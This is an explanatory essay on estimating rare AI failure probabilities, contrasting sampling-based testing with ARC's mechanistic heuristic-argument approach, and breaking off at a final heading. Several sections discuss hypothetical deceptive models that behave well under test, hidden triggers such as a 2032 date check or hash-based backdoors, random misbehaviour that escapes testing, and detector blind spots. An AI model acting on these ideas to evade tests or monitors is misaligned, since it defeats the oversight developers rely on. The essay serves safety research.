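# Does estimating rare AI failures require understanding the model's internals?

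## What is low-probability estimation, and when does ordinary testing fail?

Low-probability estimation means estimating how often a machine learning model will produce a certain kind of output when that output is too rare to turn up in random tests. The output is usually harmful, such as usable instructions for making a poison gas. Engineers faced this problem long before AI researchers did. *Rare Event Simulation* (Beck and Zuev, 2015) describes it for bridges and buildings in earthquakes and for aircraft in turbulence, where failures have a probability of perhaps one in a thousand or less and each simulated trial takes a lot of computing time. For language models, later work has adopted the formulation in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), a paper from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of making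 AI systems safe.

ARC's researchers think that reliable estimates of the probability of rare failures will require an explanation of how the model computes its outputs. Other researchers estimate this probability statistically, from the outputs of test runs, and consider that a workable basis for safety decisions.

### The quantity to estimate

Wu and Hilton define the target as a single number:

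*p* = Pr[ *C*(*M*(*x*)) = 1 ], where *x* is a random draw from *D*.

In words, *p* is the probability that a random input leads the model to an output that counts as a failure. The definition has three parts, and each involves some difficulty that is easy to miss.

*M* is the model, treated as a function from inputs to outputs. The Alignment Research Center's 2024 essay *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* uses the example of an AI engineering assistant that receives a project description and suggests an action. Many language models generate text partly at random, so the same description can produce different suggestions. The definition still works because the random choices can count as part of the input. It is a more serious complication that real assistants write long answers, run programs and react to the results. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton accepts that a useful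 method would have to handle all of this and calls the requirement "scarily ambitious".

*D* is the input distribution, the specified random source of the model's inputs. It might be a sample of past user queries, a program that strings together random words, or a red team, meaning a group of people or AI systems that try to provoke bad behaviour. A red team counts because its procedure also generates inputs with some randomness. The failure probability *p* depends on both the model and *D*, so it is defined only once *D* has been specified.

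*C* is the catastrophe detector, a program that labels an output 1 if it counts as a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The Alignment Research Center uses "catastrophe" only for behaviour that must never occur in the real world, such as destroying all life on Earth. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is terrible but does not qualify. The program can itself contain an AI model, so it can detect more than trivial properties such as whether a given word appears. For example, Wu and Hilton suggest formalising "the model writes buggy code" by asking GPT-4 whether the code contains bugs and checking whether the answer ends in "YES".

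ARC's default plan for such a detector is to have a weaker but trusted model examine the stronger model's suggestions, giving it extra time and letting it ask questions. The weaker model might miss a dangerous plan or flag a harmless one. ARC concedes that it does not know how to build a good enough detector, and treats this as a separate problem from estimating how often a given detector fires. The definition of failure affects the estimated failure rate even in much less dramatic settings, so *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports rates under three definitions: harmful answers only, harmful answers plus any failure to refuse, and all of these plus gibberish.

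### What a clean run of tests proves

The obvious way to estimate *p* is to draw *N* inputs from *D*, run the model on each and report the fraction that fail. This is called naive sampling or Monte Carlo sampling. The estimate is correct on average, and its accuracy depends on how many failures the tester can expect to see. Beck and Zuev point out that accuracy does not depend on how many dimensions the input has or how irregular the set of failing inputs is.

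Suppose a model's true failure probability is *p* = 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million, and a developer runs *N* = 10⁵ tests. The chance that every test passes is (1 − *p*)ᴺ ≈ e^(−*Np*) = e^(−0.01), or about 99%. A model with a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰ would almost certainly pass every test too, so a perfect score wouldn't let the developer tell the three models apart.

Passing every test puts an upper limit on the plausible values of *p*. The chance of passing all *N* tests is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*N*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After *N* clean tests, a developer can therefore say with 95% confidence only that *p* is below about 3/*N*. Medicine has used this "rule of three" for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons who take an absence of complications as proof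 of safety, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require it for side effects that no trial participant suffered.

The table applies this arithmetic to a model that people use a billion times a day. Its true failure probability is 10⁻⁷, so it fails about 100 times a day.

| Tests run | Chance that all pass | Upper bound on *p* after a clean run | Daily failures the bound still allows |
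|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 99.995% | 0.57% | 5.7 million |
| 2,100 | 99.98% | 0.14% | 1.4 million |
| 100,000 | 99% | 0.003% | 30,000 |
| 30 million | 5% | 0.00001% | 100 |

Estimating *p* takes even more tests than putting an upper bound on it. The typical relative error of naive sampling is about 1/√(*Np*), so an error of 10% requires *N* = 100/*p*, because the tester needs to see about 100 failures, a count that varies by about 10 from one run to the next. At *p* = 10⁻⁷ this means a billion tests, as many as the number of times the model is used in a day.

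The first two rows of the table are the sizes of real safety benchmarks. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight public suites, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. These suites can detect common failures. A model that misbehaves on one prompt in a hundred has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 prompts without a failure. But a model that misbehaves on one prompt in a thousand would pass all 313 prompts of the StrongREJECT benchmark, a set of harmful requests, 73% of the time. Researchers who study low-probability estimation mostly work with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, far below what these suites can detect.

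All of this assumes that the tests are independent draws from *D*, but published results often have a different structure. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one zero or near-zero result from each of several developers. The OpenAI figure came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic's was a count of tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google's was a count of challenges, each considered solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. None of these counts can be used directly as *N* in the formula, and a reported 0% with no denominator supports no bound. Because the paper covers only one selected result per developer, it cannot show how common such reporting is.

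Testers can also miss failures by asking each question only once. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put the 313 StrongREJECT requests to five safety-trained models without trying to trick them. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, which did best of the five on the single-answer test, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The models are fairly small and the requests were all harmful, so we can infer little about everyday use from these percentages. But they do show that a model that refuses a request when asked once will often comply if asked enough times.

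### Scale of use and distribution shift

A failure probability of one in ten million matters partly because AI models are now used so often. Expected failures equal the number of uses times the failure probability *p*. OpenAI alone had more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, contrast the hundreds or thousands of queries in a typical evaluation set with the billions that deployed models process daily. Even a service with a million queries a day will average one failure a day at *p* = 10⁻⁶.

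How much this matters depends on the failure. A company can tolerate and correct a hundred rude answers among a billion. But if a single occurrence would be a disaster, as with *C* in ARC's sense, the developer needs *p* to be so small that the expected number of occurrences over the model's lifetime stays well below one.

Tiny probabilities also matter because of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was tested on and those it receives in use. A failure with probability 10⁻¹⁰ under the test distribution may be common under another. The shift can be accidental, as when people start to use a model for a new kind of work, or deliberate, as when someone finds a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets past a model's safety training, and sends it repeatedly. Hilton names distribution shift as the main reason to care about tiny probabilities. On this view, a small *p* matters more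 as a sign that the model has a bad behaviour, which other circumstances could bring out, than as a direct prediction of failures.

This second motive is harder to quantify. An estimate made under *D* is valid for *D*, and the Alignment Research Center admits that it might be "highly uninformative" about what happens in practice. Its partial remedy is to choose a broader *D*, by adding noise to ordinary inputs or using the red team's own procedure, so that realistic dangerous inputs get some probability. A broader distribution makes each dangerous input rarer, which increases the need for methods that work at very small *p*. The remedy still fails if the testers could not have imagined the dangerous input.

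Developers' standard response to rare bad behaviour is adversarial training. A red team searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, the developer trains the model until those inputs no longer do so, and the process repeats. This method can remove only the failures that somebody finds, and Wu and Hilton note that training against one search method generally gives weak protection against another. Low-probability estimation aims only to estimate the probability of misbehaviour. But a good estimate could also improve training, because a developer could adjust the model to lower it.

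ARC worries most about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well while it believes it is being trained or tested, and intends to behave otherwise later. Such a model would pass ordinary tests because it recognises them as tests, though it might very occasionally mistake a test for real use and misbehave. A harmless model would almost never produce a complicated catastrophic plan by chance. If so, *p* differs between the two models even when no practical amount of testing can tell them apart, and an estimate of *p* could be far off and still distinguish them.

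### Access to internals and explanations of them

A black-box method estimates *p* by running the model and observing its outputs, while a white-box method computes the estimate from the model's weights (the numbers set in training) or its activations (the intermediate numbers the model calculates for a particular input).

The border between black-box and white-box methods is blurred, mainly because of gradients. A gradient measures how the output would change if the input changed slightly, and calculating it requires the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) therefore lists gradients under white-box access, along with weights, activations and the ability to retrain the model. It calls partial access, for example to some activations, grey-box. ARC's researchers, however, count a search for failing inputs as black-box even when gradients guide it, in line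 with the habit of calling ordinary training black-box. Hilton concedes that the split is "a little bit arbitrary". ARC's usage is the relevant one here because it concerns the kind of evidence an estimate rests on, while the audit paper's concerns what an outside inspector may access.

A method can use a model's internals without explaining them. Angell and colleagues add a vector to the model's activations to make harmful answers more likely, sample from the altered model, and then correct the estimate for the change, a technique called importance sampling. This requires access to the internals, but the estimate still comes from counting harmful answers, and the method does not explain why the model produces them. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) makes more use of the internals, fitting a probability distribution to the activations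 and moving samples step by step towards the region where the rare output occurs. This method also works without any description of the computation that produced the activations.

ARC uses "explanation" to mean a formal description of the model's structure that an algorithm can use to deduce an estimate. Hilton remarks that the word may be a poor choice, since people need not be able to understand the description. The description matters because it permits deduction, whereas sampling is inductive. If a few test runs give a high value, sampling relies on the assumption that whatever caused it is also present in untested cases, without identifying the cause. A mechanistic estimate cannot rely on that assumption and has to identify the cause.

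The chance that ten fair dice all show a six is about one in 60 million. Anyone who knows how dice work can calculate this without throwing them, but measuring it to within 10% would take about six billion throws of all ten. A neural network is far more complicated than ten dice, and its parts do not behave independently, but ARC's programme is a bet that the same kind of deduction is still possible.

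### The two positions

ARC's strongest argument is that sampling cannot detect failures that occur only on inputs testers cannot produce. The outputs testers see are then the same whether or not the model is safe, but the weights differ. ARC also conjectures a "matching sampling principle", which says that a mechanistic method given a suitable explanation can estimate anything sampling can, at least as well and with the same amount of computation. If this is right, mechanistic estimates would be at least as good where sampling works, and could still give a probability of failure where sampling finds no failures.

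The strongest statistical reply is that failures rarely come without warning. A model that will eventually give a dangerous answer to one query in a million already has a raised chance of giving it to many others, and those chances can be measured. Jones and colleagues find that the highest of these chances grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases, so a small evaluation can forecast the risk in a much larger deployment. A developer deciding on a release mostly needs to know the order of magnitude of the risk under realistic use, and can estimate this now from existing models. Jones and colleagues claim somewhat less for their method, which they tested on deployments up to a thousand times larger than the evaluation, with no distribution shift. The dispute is therefore sharpest over failures that give no measurable warning, either because a narrow condition triggers them or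 because the model is avoiding them on purpose.

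## Why might searching for bad inputs miss the dangerous ones?

In its 2024 essay on tail risk, the Alignment Research Center uses the example of an AI engineering assistant. The developer wants to know that no project description will ever lead the assistant to suggest something like building a doomsday device.

ARC assumes that this developer, unlike real ones, has a catastrophe detector with a reasonable chance of catching any catastrophic suggestion, and can find a useful assistant that almost never sets it off. The main restriction is that the developer has the resources to run the detector during training, but not on every suggestion after release. Even checking every suggestion might not be enough, because in an emergency there may be no safe alternative to the action the detector blocks. So the developer has to deal with the problem before release.

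The usual way to search for bad inputs is adversarial training. ARC describes three ways it could miss a dangerous one. Ordinary users might try things the red team didn't think of. Hostile users might search harder than the red team did. Or the assistant might behave well whenever it suspects it is in training. A bigger red team would help with the first two problems, but it might not help at all if the assistant can recognise the red team's tests.

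### The argument in premises

Set out as a list, the argument that runs through this essay and Hilton's October 2025 talk is roughly this:

1. A model can have a catastrophic failure that occurs only on very rare inputs.
2. A black-box method can detect such a failure only by finding an input that causes it.
3. For some failures, no affordable search will find such an input.
4. The machinery that recognises the trigger and produces the failure is in the model's weights, whether or not anyone ever supplies the trigger.
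5. A method that analyses this machinery can estimate how often the failure would occur under a given distribution, without finding a single failing input.
6. Developers can construct a distribution that contains the trigger and a detector that recognises the failure.

Therefore, developers who want reliable estimates for such failures need a method that analyses the model's internals.

A black-box method may not need to find a failing input to estimate the risk of rare catastrophic failures. Jones and colleagues, for example, extrapolate to answers that are still too unlikely to appear in tests. But their forecasts rely on advance warning, and a model that fails only when it receives a specific signal may not give any.

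### A model that waits for 2032

Hilton's main example is a model that silently estimates the current year from clues in every input, such as the dates on newspaper articles. Its training data all come from the past, but its developers have trained it to cope with later material, so it can recognize, to some extent, evidence of a later date. It behaves exactly as its developers want until it concludes that the year is 2032, and then it does something completely different.

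A tester who suspected this could take some recent articles, change the dates to 2032 and see what the model does. Hilton doubts that this would work on an intelligent model, because the articles would contain inconsistencies. They might name a president whom the model considers unlikely to be in office by then. The model needs to detect only one such mistake to behave well, and the tester would then see the same result as for a model with no hidden trigger.

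Hilton suggests that instead of trying to write one convincing article, the tester randomly fill in the president's name and any other details that might reveal the article is fake. Suppose there are ten such details with a hundred possible values each, and only one combination would trigger the bad behaviour. A random article then has a 10⁻²⁰ probability of triggering it. The tester will almost certainly never find that article by sampling and can't say which one it is. But the distribution includes it, so *p* is no longer zero, and a method that can estimate very small probabilities could detect the risk.

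So far, black-box search looks difficult but not impossible, because a tester with a better forger, perhaps another AI model, might produce inputs that convincingly appear to come from 2032. But in a footnote, the Alignment Research Center describes a case in which better forgeries would not help. A deceptive model might misbehave at random with some small probability, without trying to distinguish tests from real use. If it did so once in a billion answers, it would almost certainly pass every test. Searching for dangerous inputs would be pointless, because all inputs would be equally dangerous.

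### A trigger that nobody can find

With cryptography, a trigger can be easy to check but infeasible to find. A hash function turns an input of any length into a fixed-length string of bits that looks random. Computing the hash of a given input is quick, but for a good hash function, no known method finds an input with a chosen hash much faster than guessing. Hilton's example is a model that misbehaves when the input hashes to a long string of zeros.

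Suppose the hash has to start with 100 zero bits. The model could check this almost instantly, but only about one input in 10³⁰ would pass. A computer that tried a trillion inputs a second would need about 40 billion years to find one. Gradients would not speed up the search, because the slightest change to an input scrambles its hash and nothing indicates that an input is close to passing.

Estimating how often something happens can be far easier than finding an example of it. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with a model that outputs the 256-bit SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input that produces one particular output is infeasible. But if we treat the hash as random, we can calculate the probability of that output as 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷, without running the model.

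This is the strongest part of ARC's argument, but it concerns only the worst case. Someone could build a model whose failures no practical search would find. The hash example doesn't show whether ordinary training produces such models. Hilton calls the example theoretical, and thinks black-box methods could still be useful even if they fail in the worst case.

A failure that nobody can trigger is harmless. A hash trigger becomes dangerous if somebody already has the input that activates it or will find it later. For example, an attacker might choose a secret password and build only its hash into the model. The Alignment Research Center suggests that a deceptive model might pick a cryptographic puzzle that it expects people to solve one day.

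### Estimating a failure without an example

One way to estimate the probability of an unseen failure is to break the failure into parts that are common enough to measure. For the 2032 model, Hilton imagines three neurons that each respond to a different detail, such as the president's name. An algorithm that inspects the network might find that the bad behaviour occurs whenever all three fire together, even without identifying an input that would cause this.

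The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) has a worked example of the arithmetic. Suppose a detector flags an output only if it meets three conditions, each of which holds for one output in a million. Suppose also that someone who understands the model, the detector and the input distribution can tell that the three conditions are independent. The probability that all three hold is then

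10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Observing the combination directly would take roughly 10¹⁸ samples. Measuring the conditions separately takes about a million samples each, or 3 million in all.

Three million samples give only a rough estimate, because each condition is expected to occur only once in a million samples. To be more accurate, the tester could draw 100 million samples and check each for all three conditions. Each condition would then occur about 100 times, and the product would have a typical error of about 17%. Direct sampling would need about 3 × 10¹⁹ samples, or 300 billion times as many, to be as accurate.

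Nearly all of this advantage comes from knowing that the conditions are independent, which a tester can't learn by counting each one separately. Suppose that one in ten million inputs is of an unusual kind that meets all three conditions. These inputs would account for only a tenth of the occurrences of each condition, so a tester who measured the conditions separately would notice nothing odd. But the true joint probability would be at least 10⁻⁷, a hundred billion times the estimate. ARC calls its example simplistic and expects the structure of real networks to be far more sophisticated.

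David Matolcsi, a theoretical researcher at ARC until January 2025, doubts that a model's internals will always contain the information needed to estimate the probability of a rare failure. Matolcsi's *Low Probability Estimation* (2025) gives the example of an AI that behaves catastrophically if a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. If each property appears in two prompts out of 10,000 and the three are independent, the probability that a prompt has all three is about 10⁻¹¹. But the properties may well be correlated in the prompts people write. That correlation comes from how people behave, so the model's weights may not reflect it.

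According to Matolcsi, ARC's answer is that an estimate only has to account for correlations the model has learned. This standard is sensible for catching a model that is planning something, since such a model needs some expectation of when its opportunity will come. Matolcsi accepts the standard as reasonable but thinks it makes the method much less useful for predicting ordinary misbehaviour, because a model usually hasn't learned how often users will happen to provoke it.

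### Training against the estimate

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to use these estimates mainly to make models safer. It proposes adjusting the input distribution *D* to make the failure rate as high as possible while training the model *M* to make it as low as possible. Hilton also mentions a simpler use, in which a developer calculates the estimate for several models and rejects those with high estimates.

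Ordinary adversarial training is a special case of the two-sided scheme in which the distribution puts all its probability on a single input. *p* is then 1 if that input causes a failure and 0 if it doesn't, so a red team can raise *p* only by finding a failing input. A red team that can't find one can't write a finite list of inputs with a failure rate above zero either. ARC's scheme also allows broader distributions, which may contain failing inputs that nobody has found.

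Wu and Hilton write that if the estimate changes smoothly with the model's weights, a developer can lower it by gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks. An importance sampling estimate is made up of failing inputs that the search has found, so lowering it amounts to training on those inputs, as in adversarial training. An estimate from the model's internals needs no failing inputs, so lowering it could reduce failures that adversarial training would never reach.

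In the 2032 case, the first process would randomise the details of the articles until the estimate rose above zero. Training would then weaken the link between the three neurons and the bad behaviour, even though nobody had written an article that fooled the model. Fine-tuning on examples can't do this because, as the LessWrong essay *Where did D go* points out, if no example reaches the dangerous part of the model, training has no signal to change it.

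Latent adversarial training already lets developers train a model without finding inputs on which it fails, and without explaining how it works. They alter the model's activations directly until it misbehaves, then train it to behave well despite the alterations. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* likens this to sampling from a crude model of the activations, which adds random noise to the observed ones. So the failure of input search is a reason to work with a model's internals, but it doesn't show that developers must explain them. ARC can fairly reply that latent adversarial training gives no estimate of *p*, so developers still won't know how much risk remains.

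Matolcsi finds the idea of training on distributions promising, and thinks it could be useful even with much simpler tools than ARC's. But training could exploit any errors in the estimate, lowering it by hiding the bad behaviour from the estimator instead of removing it. Very small estimates may also provide too weak a signal to change the model. Matolcsi argues this for a trigger based on factorising the number RSA-2048, and an ARC researcher who commented on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), another of Matolcsi's essays, counted it among the most serious objections.

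### Choosing the distribution

Hilton's audience asked several questions about the choice of *D*. One listener asked why, if distribution shift is the main concern, we should expect to learn anything about a hostile distribution from the probability of catastrophe on an ordinary one. Hilton replied that ARC's approach generalises adversarial training, which has the same problem because it also depends on someone thinking up plausible situations, but was not sure this was a very good answer. It shows that ARC's approach is no worse off than adversarial training on this point, but does not resolve the difficulty.

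Another listener asked how anyone would find a distribution that contains triggers, and mentioned the human taste for ice cream, an example from the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nobody who knew only how evolution shaped human appetites would have predicted that people would like something frozen. A model's triggers could be just as hard to predict.

Hilton's first reply was to randomise the details, as with the newspapers. His second was that a tester can describe a distribution without being able to produce any inputs from it. For example, the tester could ask for the failure rate on "inputs whose hash starts with 100 zeros". No one can supply such an input, but an algorithm based on an understanding of the model could work out that the model fails on all of them. Under this description *p* rises from about 10⁻³⁰ to 1, so the training signal is no longer weak.

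Both replies work only if the tester has some idea of what to look for. A tester who suspects that dates matter can randomise the details around them, and one who suspects a hash can describe it. The ice cream question was about triggers that nobody suspects, which can be very simple. *Where did D go* imagines a system whose sensors report four significant figures in real use and three on the test platform. Any tester could include four-figure readings, but only if they thought the difference might matter.

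Even if developers have a suspicion to work from, they may find it hard to build the distribution. Matolcsi doubts that they can describe complex distributions in which every sample looks realistic, and thinks it is even harder to predict that a model will misbehave somewhere in one of them without knowing where.

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) long-term answer is to understand the input distribution "as well as the AI system" does. If a model predicts that some future input will be a good opportunity, the estimate should take that prediction into account, even if the testers would never have thought of the input. This would deal with unsuspected triggers, but it requires a way to extract the model's latent knowledge. ARC has worked on this problem, which it calls "eliciting latent knowledge", for years and has not solved it.

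A third listener wondered whether the probability matters, since the useful discovery is that the model contains a check for 2032. Hilton largely agreed. To estimate the probability, an algorithm has to work through the ways the failure could happen, and in doing so it would find the three neurons. Hilton described the estimation problem as a way to motivate algorithms that search a model's internal structure. If so, even an inaccurate estimate could be useful as long as the algorithm found the right mechanism.

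### Finding the structure

When a model works without outside tools, its weights determine how it responds to every input, so the mechanism behind any hidden behaviour must be in them, though people may not be able to find it. In the talk, Hilton said only that the hope is to see the 2032 branch inside the model and cut it off.

The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that no efficient method is likely to estimate such probabilities accurately for every possible model. Its example is a model that misbehaves when the input solves a logic puzzle. Each clause of the puzzle rules out one in eight of the possible inputs. If the clauses are independent, a random input solves a puzzle of 1,000 clauses with probability (7/8)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁵⁸. This is the correct average over randomly chosen puzzles. But it could be far too low for a puzzle that someone selected because it has many solutions,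 and inspecting the puzzle might not reveal this in any reasonable time.

ARC responds that someone or some process selected the puzzle. If training produced it, then the information that makes it special was available during training. ARC therefore hopes to build an explanation alongside training, starting from the assumption that the model is random and revising it as training adds structure.

This helps less with a finished model from an untrusted source. Hilton concedes that it may be infeasible to tell from the weights whether a model contains a backdoor (a trigger someone planted on purpose), and that an algorithm may need someone to point it out. Inspecting the weights may therefore miss some of the same triggers that black-box search misses. ARC's argument is stronger for developers who can follow a model's training from the start than for auditors who receive only the finished model.

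### What the detector has to do

The estimate also depends on the catastrophe detector, and some of the detector's errors matter much more than others. The Alignment Research Center can tolerate a detector that misses most catastrophes. If it catches one in a thousand, the estimate will be a thousand times too low, but a deceptive model will still score far higher than a harmless one. The problem is serious if the detector can never recognise a certain kind of catastrophe. A deceptive model that knew which kind could cause only those catastrophes, and its estimated failure rate would be zero.

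False alarms cause the opposite problem. Image classifiers mislabel some specially altered pictures, and a detector may likewise mistake some harmless outputs for catastrophes. If a harmless model produces such outputs more often than a deceptive model produces catastrophic ones, the estimate can't distinguish the two models. Wu and Hilton therefore want a definition of catastrophe so strict that no model could meet it by accident.

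This becomes harder as the probabilities of interest get smaller. In the example with three conditions, the real failure has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. A detector that raised a false alarm once in a trillion outputs would be very reliable by ordinary standards, but its false alarms would outnumber the real failures by a million to one. Broadening *D* to include unsuspected triggers could cause more false alarms, because it adds strange inputs on which a harmless model may produce strange outputs.

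According to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, ARC's researchers mostly treated a reliable detector as a temporary assumption, one they hoped to drop once they had learned from the simpler problem. For an imperfect detector, they plan to check whether an output looks harmless because it is harmless or because the model made it look that way.

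## What would an explanation have to contain?

ARC's estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ for a failure with three conditions is correct only if the conditions are independent, and counting each one separately can't show whether they are. ARC assumes independence as a first guess, then corrects the guess wherever someone can identify a connection. An explanation is then a collection of these connections in a form an algorithm can use.

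### Assume independence, then revise

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, state the first guess as a general rule. If we know the probability of each of two events but nothing about how they are related, we estimate the probability that both happen by multiplying the two probabilities. They call this the presumption of independence. A heuristic argument is an estimate that rests on this presumption, and anyone who later finds a connection between the events can revise the estimate.

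Their main example is twin primes, pairs of prime numbers that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A random number below a large *N* is prime with probability about 1/ln *N*, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold with probability about 1/(ln *N*)², so there would be about *N*/(ln *N*)² twin prime pairs below *N*. But every prime above 2 is odd, so if *x* is prime then *x* + 2 is odd too, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random number. Divisibility by 3, 5 and larger primes lowers the probability by smaller amounts. Together, the known corrections raise the first estimate by about 30%.

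Corrections can be far larger than this. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) estimates how many completed Sudoku grids exist. A grid has 81 cells and 27 rules: each row, column and three-by-three box must contain every digit from 1 to 9 once. A random filling obeys any one rule with a probability of about 0.0009. Treating all 27 rules as independent gives an estimate of 0.00003 valid grids. A second estimate starts with only the fillings whose boxes are already correct and treats the 18 row and column rules as independent. This gives about 15,000 grids, but the true number is about 7 × 10²¹.

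Most of the remaining error comes from overlooking one connection between the rules. Three boxes side by side contain each digit three times, so if two of the three rows that run through them contain each digit once, the third must too. The same is true of columns, so six of the 18 rules hold automatically once the other 12 do, and the estimate rises to 3 × 10¹⁹. Counting exactly how the three rows fit together, while still treating rows and columns as independent of each other, gives 6.66 × 10²¹, which is within 0.2% of the true value. But nothing in the earlier calculations indicated how wrong they were.

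### How this differs from proof and from sampling

Christiano and colleagues (2022) define a heuristic estimator as a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments and always returns a best guess, even if the set is empty. A proof checker instead returns "true", "false" or no verdict, and one valid proof settles the question. Heuristic arguments are usually much easier to find than proofs, because they only have to account for the connections people have noticed, while a proof has to rule out all the others. As of 2022, mathematicians had failed for generations to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes, but the heuristic argument for it takes a few lines.

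However, a heuristic argument can give a false claim a probability of 1. The reasoning about twin primes also predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by one, but 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues therefore distinguish uncertainty due to chance, which the estimated probability covers, from the possibility that someone will find a connection the argument missed, which it doesn't cover. If a model passes *N* tests without a failure, a developer gets an upper bound of about 3/*N* on the failure probability. A heuristic estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ has no comparable bound, because its main source of error is whatever the explanation omits.

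A valid new argument can make an estimate worse. Suppose *A*, *B* and *C* are each either +1 or −1 and we want their sum. With no other information, the best guess is 0. A proof that *A* = 1 moves the guess to 1, but if *B* and *C* are both −1, the true sum is −1 and the first guess was closer. Someone who chooses which arguments to present can exploit this, and Christiano and colleagues show that for some quantities the estimate never settles, however many arguments the estimator receives. They conclude that estimates based on arguments from an untrusted source need careful interpretation. In a safety setting, it would clearly be unwise to let a suspect model choose the explanation of its own behaviour.

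Heuristic arguments are often weaker evidence than sampling. Christiano and colleagues concede that seeing a program return 1 on 1,000 random inputs is much more convincing than a heuristic argument that it nearly always returns 1, because no overlooked connection could undo the sampling result. But a heuristic argument works forward from the program's definition to its outputs, whereas sampling supports an inference back from the outputs to some unidentified cause.

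### One layer, step by step

A neural network is a long series of sums, products and simple nonlinear functions, so we can apply the same reasoning to it one layer at a time. Take three independent inputs, *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, that each follow the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). A layer combines them into two activations:

*a* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/√2 and *b* = (*x*₂ + *x*₃)/√2.

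Each activation also follows the standard normal distribution. Suppose that a failure occurs when both are greater than 3.

The simplest method is mean propagation, which tracks only the average of each quantity. It estimates the average of a sum by adding the averages of the parts, which is always correct, and the average of a product by multiplying them, which is correct only if the parts are uncorrelated. We can write "both are greater than 3" as a product by scoring each activation 1 if it is greater than 3 and 0 otherwise, then multiplying the scores. A standard normal value is greater than 3 with probability 0.00135, so each score has an average of 0.00135. Mean propagation therefore estimates the failure probability as 0.00135², or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶.

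But *a* and *b* share the input *x*₂, so they tend to be large together. Covariance propagation takes this into account by also tracking the covariance of each pair of quantities, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. For two standard normal quantities, this is the same as their correlation. The calculation has four steps:

1. Start with the inputs. Each has variance 1, and each pair has covariance 0.
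2. Multiply out the two activations: *ab* = ½(*x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₃ + *x*₂² + *x*₂*x*₃).
3. Average each term. The products of different inputs average 0 and *x*₂² averages 1, so the covariance of *a* and *b* is 0.5.
4. Find the probability that two normal quantities with correlation 0.5 are both greater than 3. It is about 8.2 × 10⁻⁵.

The second estimate is about 45 times the first, and in this case it is exact. For a whole layer, the same calculation is *A*Σ*A*ᵀ, where *A* is the layer's weight matrix and Σ is the covariance matrix of its inputs.

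The explanation in this example is the single fact that *a* and *b* are correlated. Christiano and colleagues describe a form of covariance propagation that uses less computation, in which an explanation is a list of pairs of activations. The algorithm calculates the covariances of the pairs on the list and sets all the others to zero. An empty list gives an estimate of 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, and a list containing only the pair (*a*, *b*) gives 8.2 × 10⁻⁵. A layer with 10,000 activations has about 50 million pairs, so a short list of the important ones could save a great deal of computation.

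After the weighted sums, most networks apply a nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Wu explains that the average of a normal quantity after ReLU has an exact formula, and that numerical methods can supply the covariances. In our example, each activation now has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34, and their covariance is 0.15. The activations are no longer normally distributed, since each is exactly zero half the time. Covariance propagation still treats them as normal, with these means, variances and covariance, and passes that description to the next layer.

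This simplification is the heuristic step, and it can cause large errors for rare events. ReLU doesn't change any value above 3, so each activation still exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135. But a normal quantity with mean 0.40 and variance 0.34 exceeds 3 with a probability of only about 0.000004, roughly 300 times less. Covariance propagation can therefore get every average right and still badly underestimate the probability of the extreme values that low-probability estimation depends on. Tracking connections among three or more activations gives a finer description but takes more computation.

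Leaving pairs off the list can also produce impossible results. Suppose *X*, *Y* and *Z* each have variance 1, *X* and *Y* have correlation 0.9, and so do *Y* and *Z*. If *X* and *Z* aren't on the list, the algorithm sets their correlation to zero and calculates the variance of *X* − 2*Y* + *Z* as −1.2, but a variance can't be negative. Given the other two correlations, the correlation of *X* and *Z* must be at least 0.62. Christiano and colleagues can repair this example, but they know of no repair that avoids an exponential increase in computation when more variables are connected.

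They list six properties that a reasonable estimator should have. For instance, it should never contradict a proof it has received, and irrelevant arguments shouldn't change its answer. They knew of no estimator with all six. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), heuristic arguments are common in number theory and computer science, but few people have tried to formalise the rules behind them.

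### What "mechanistic" means

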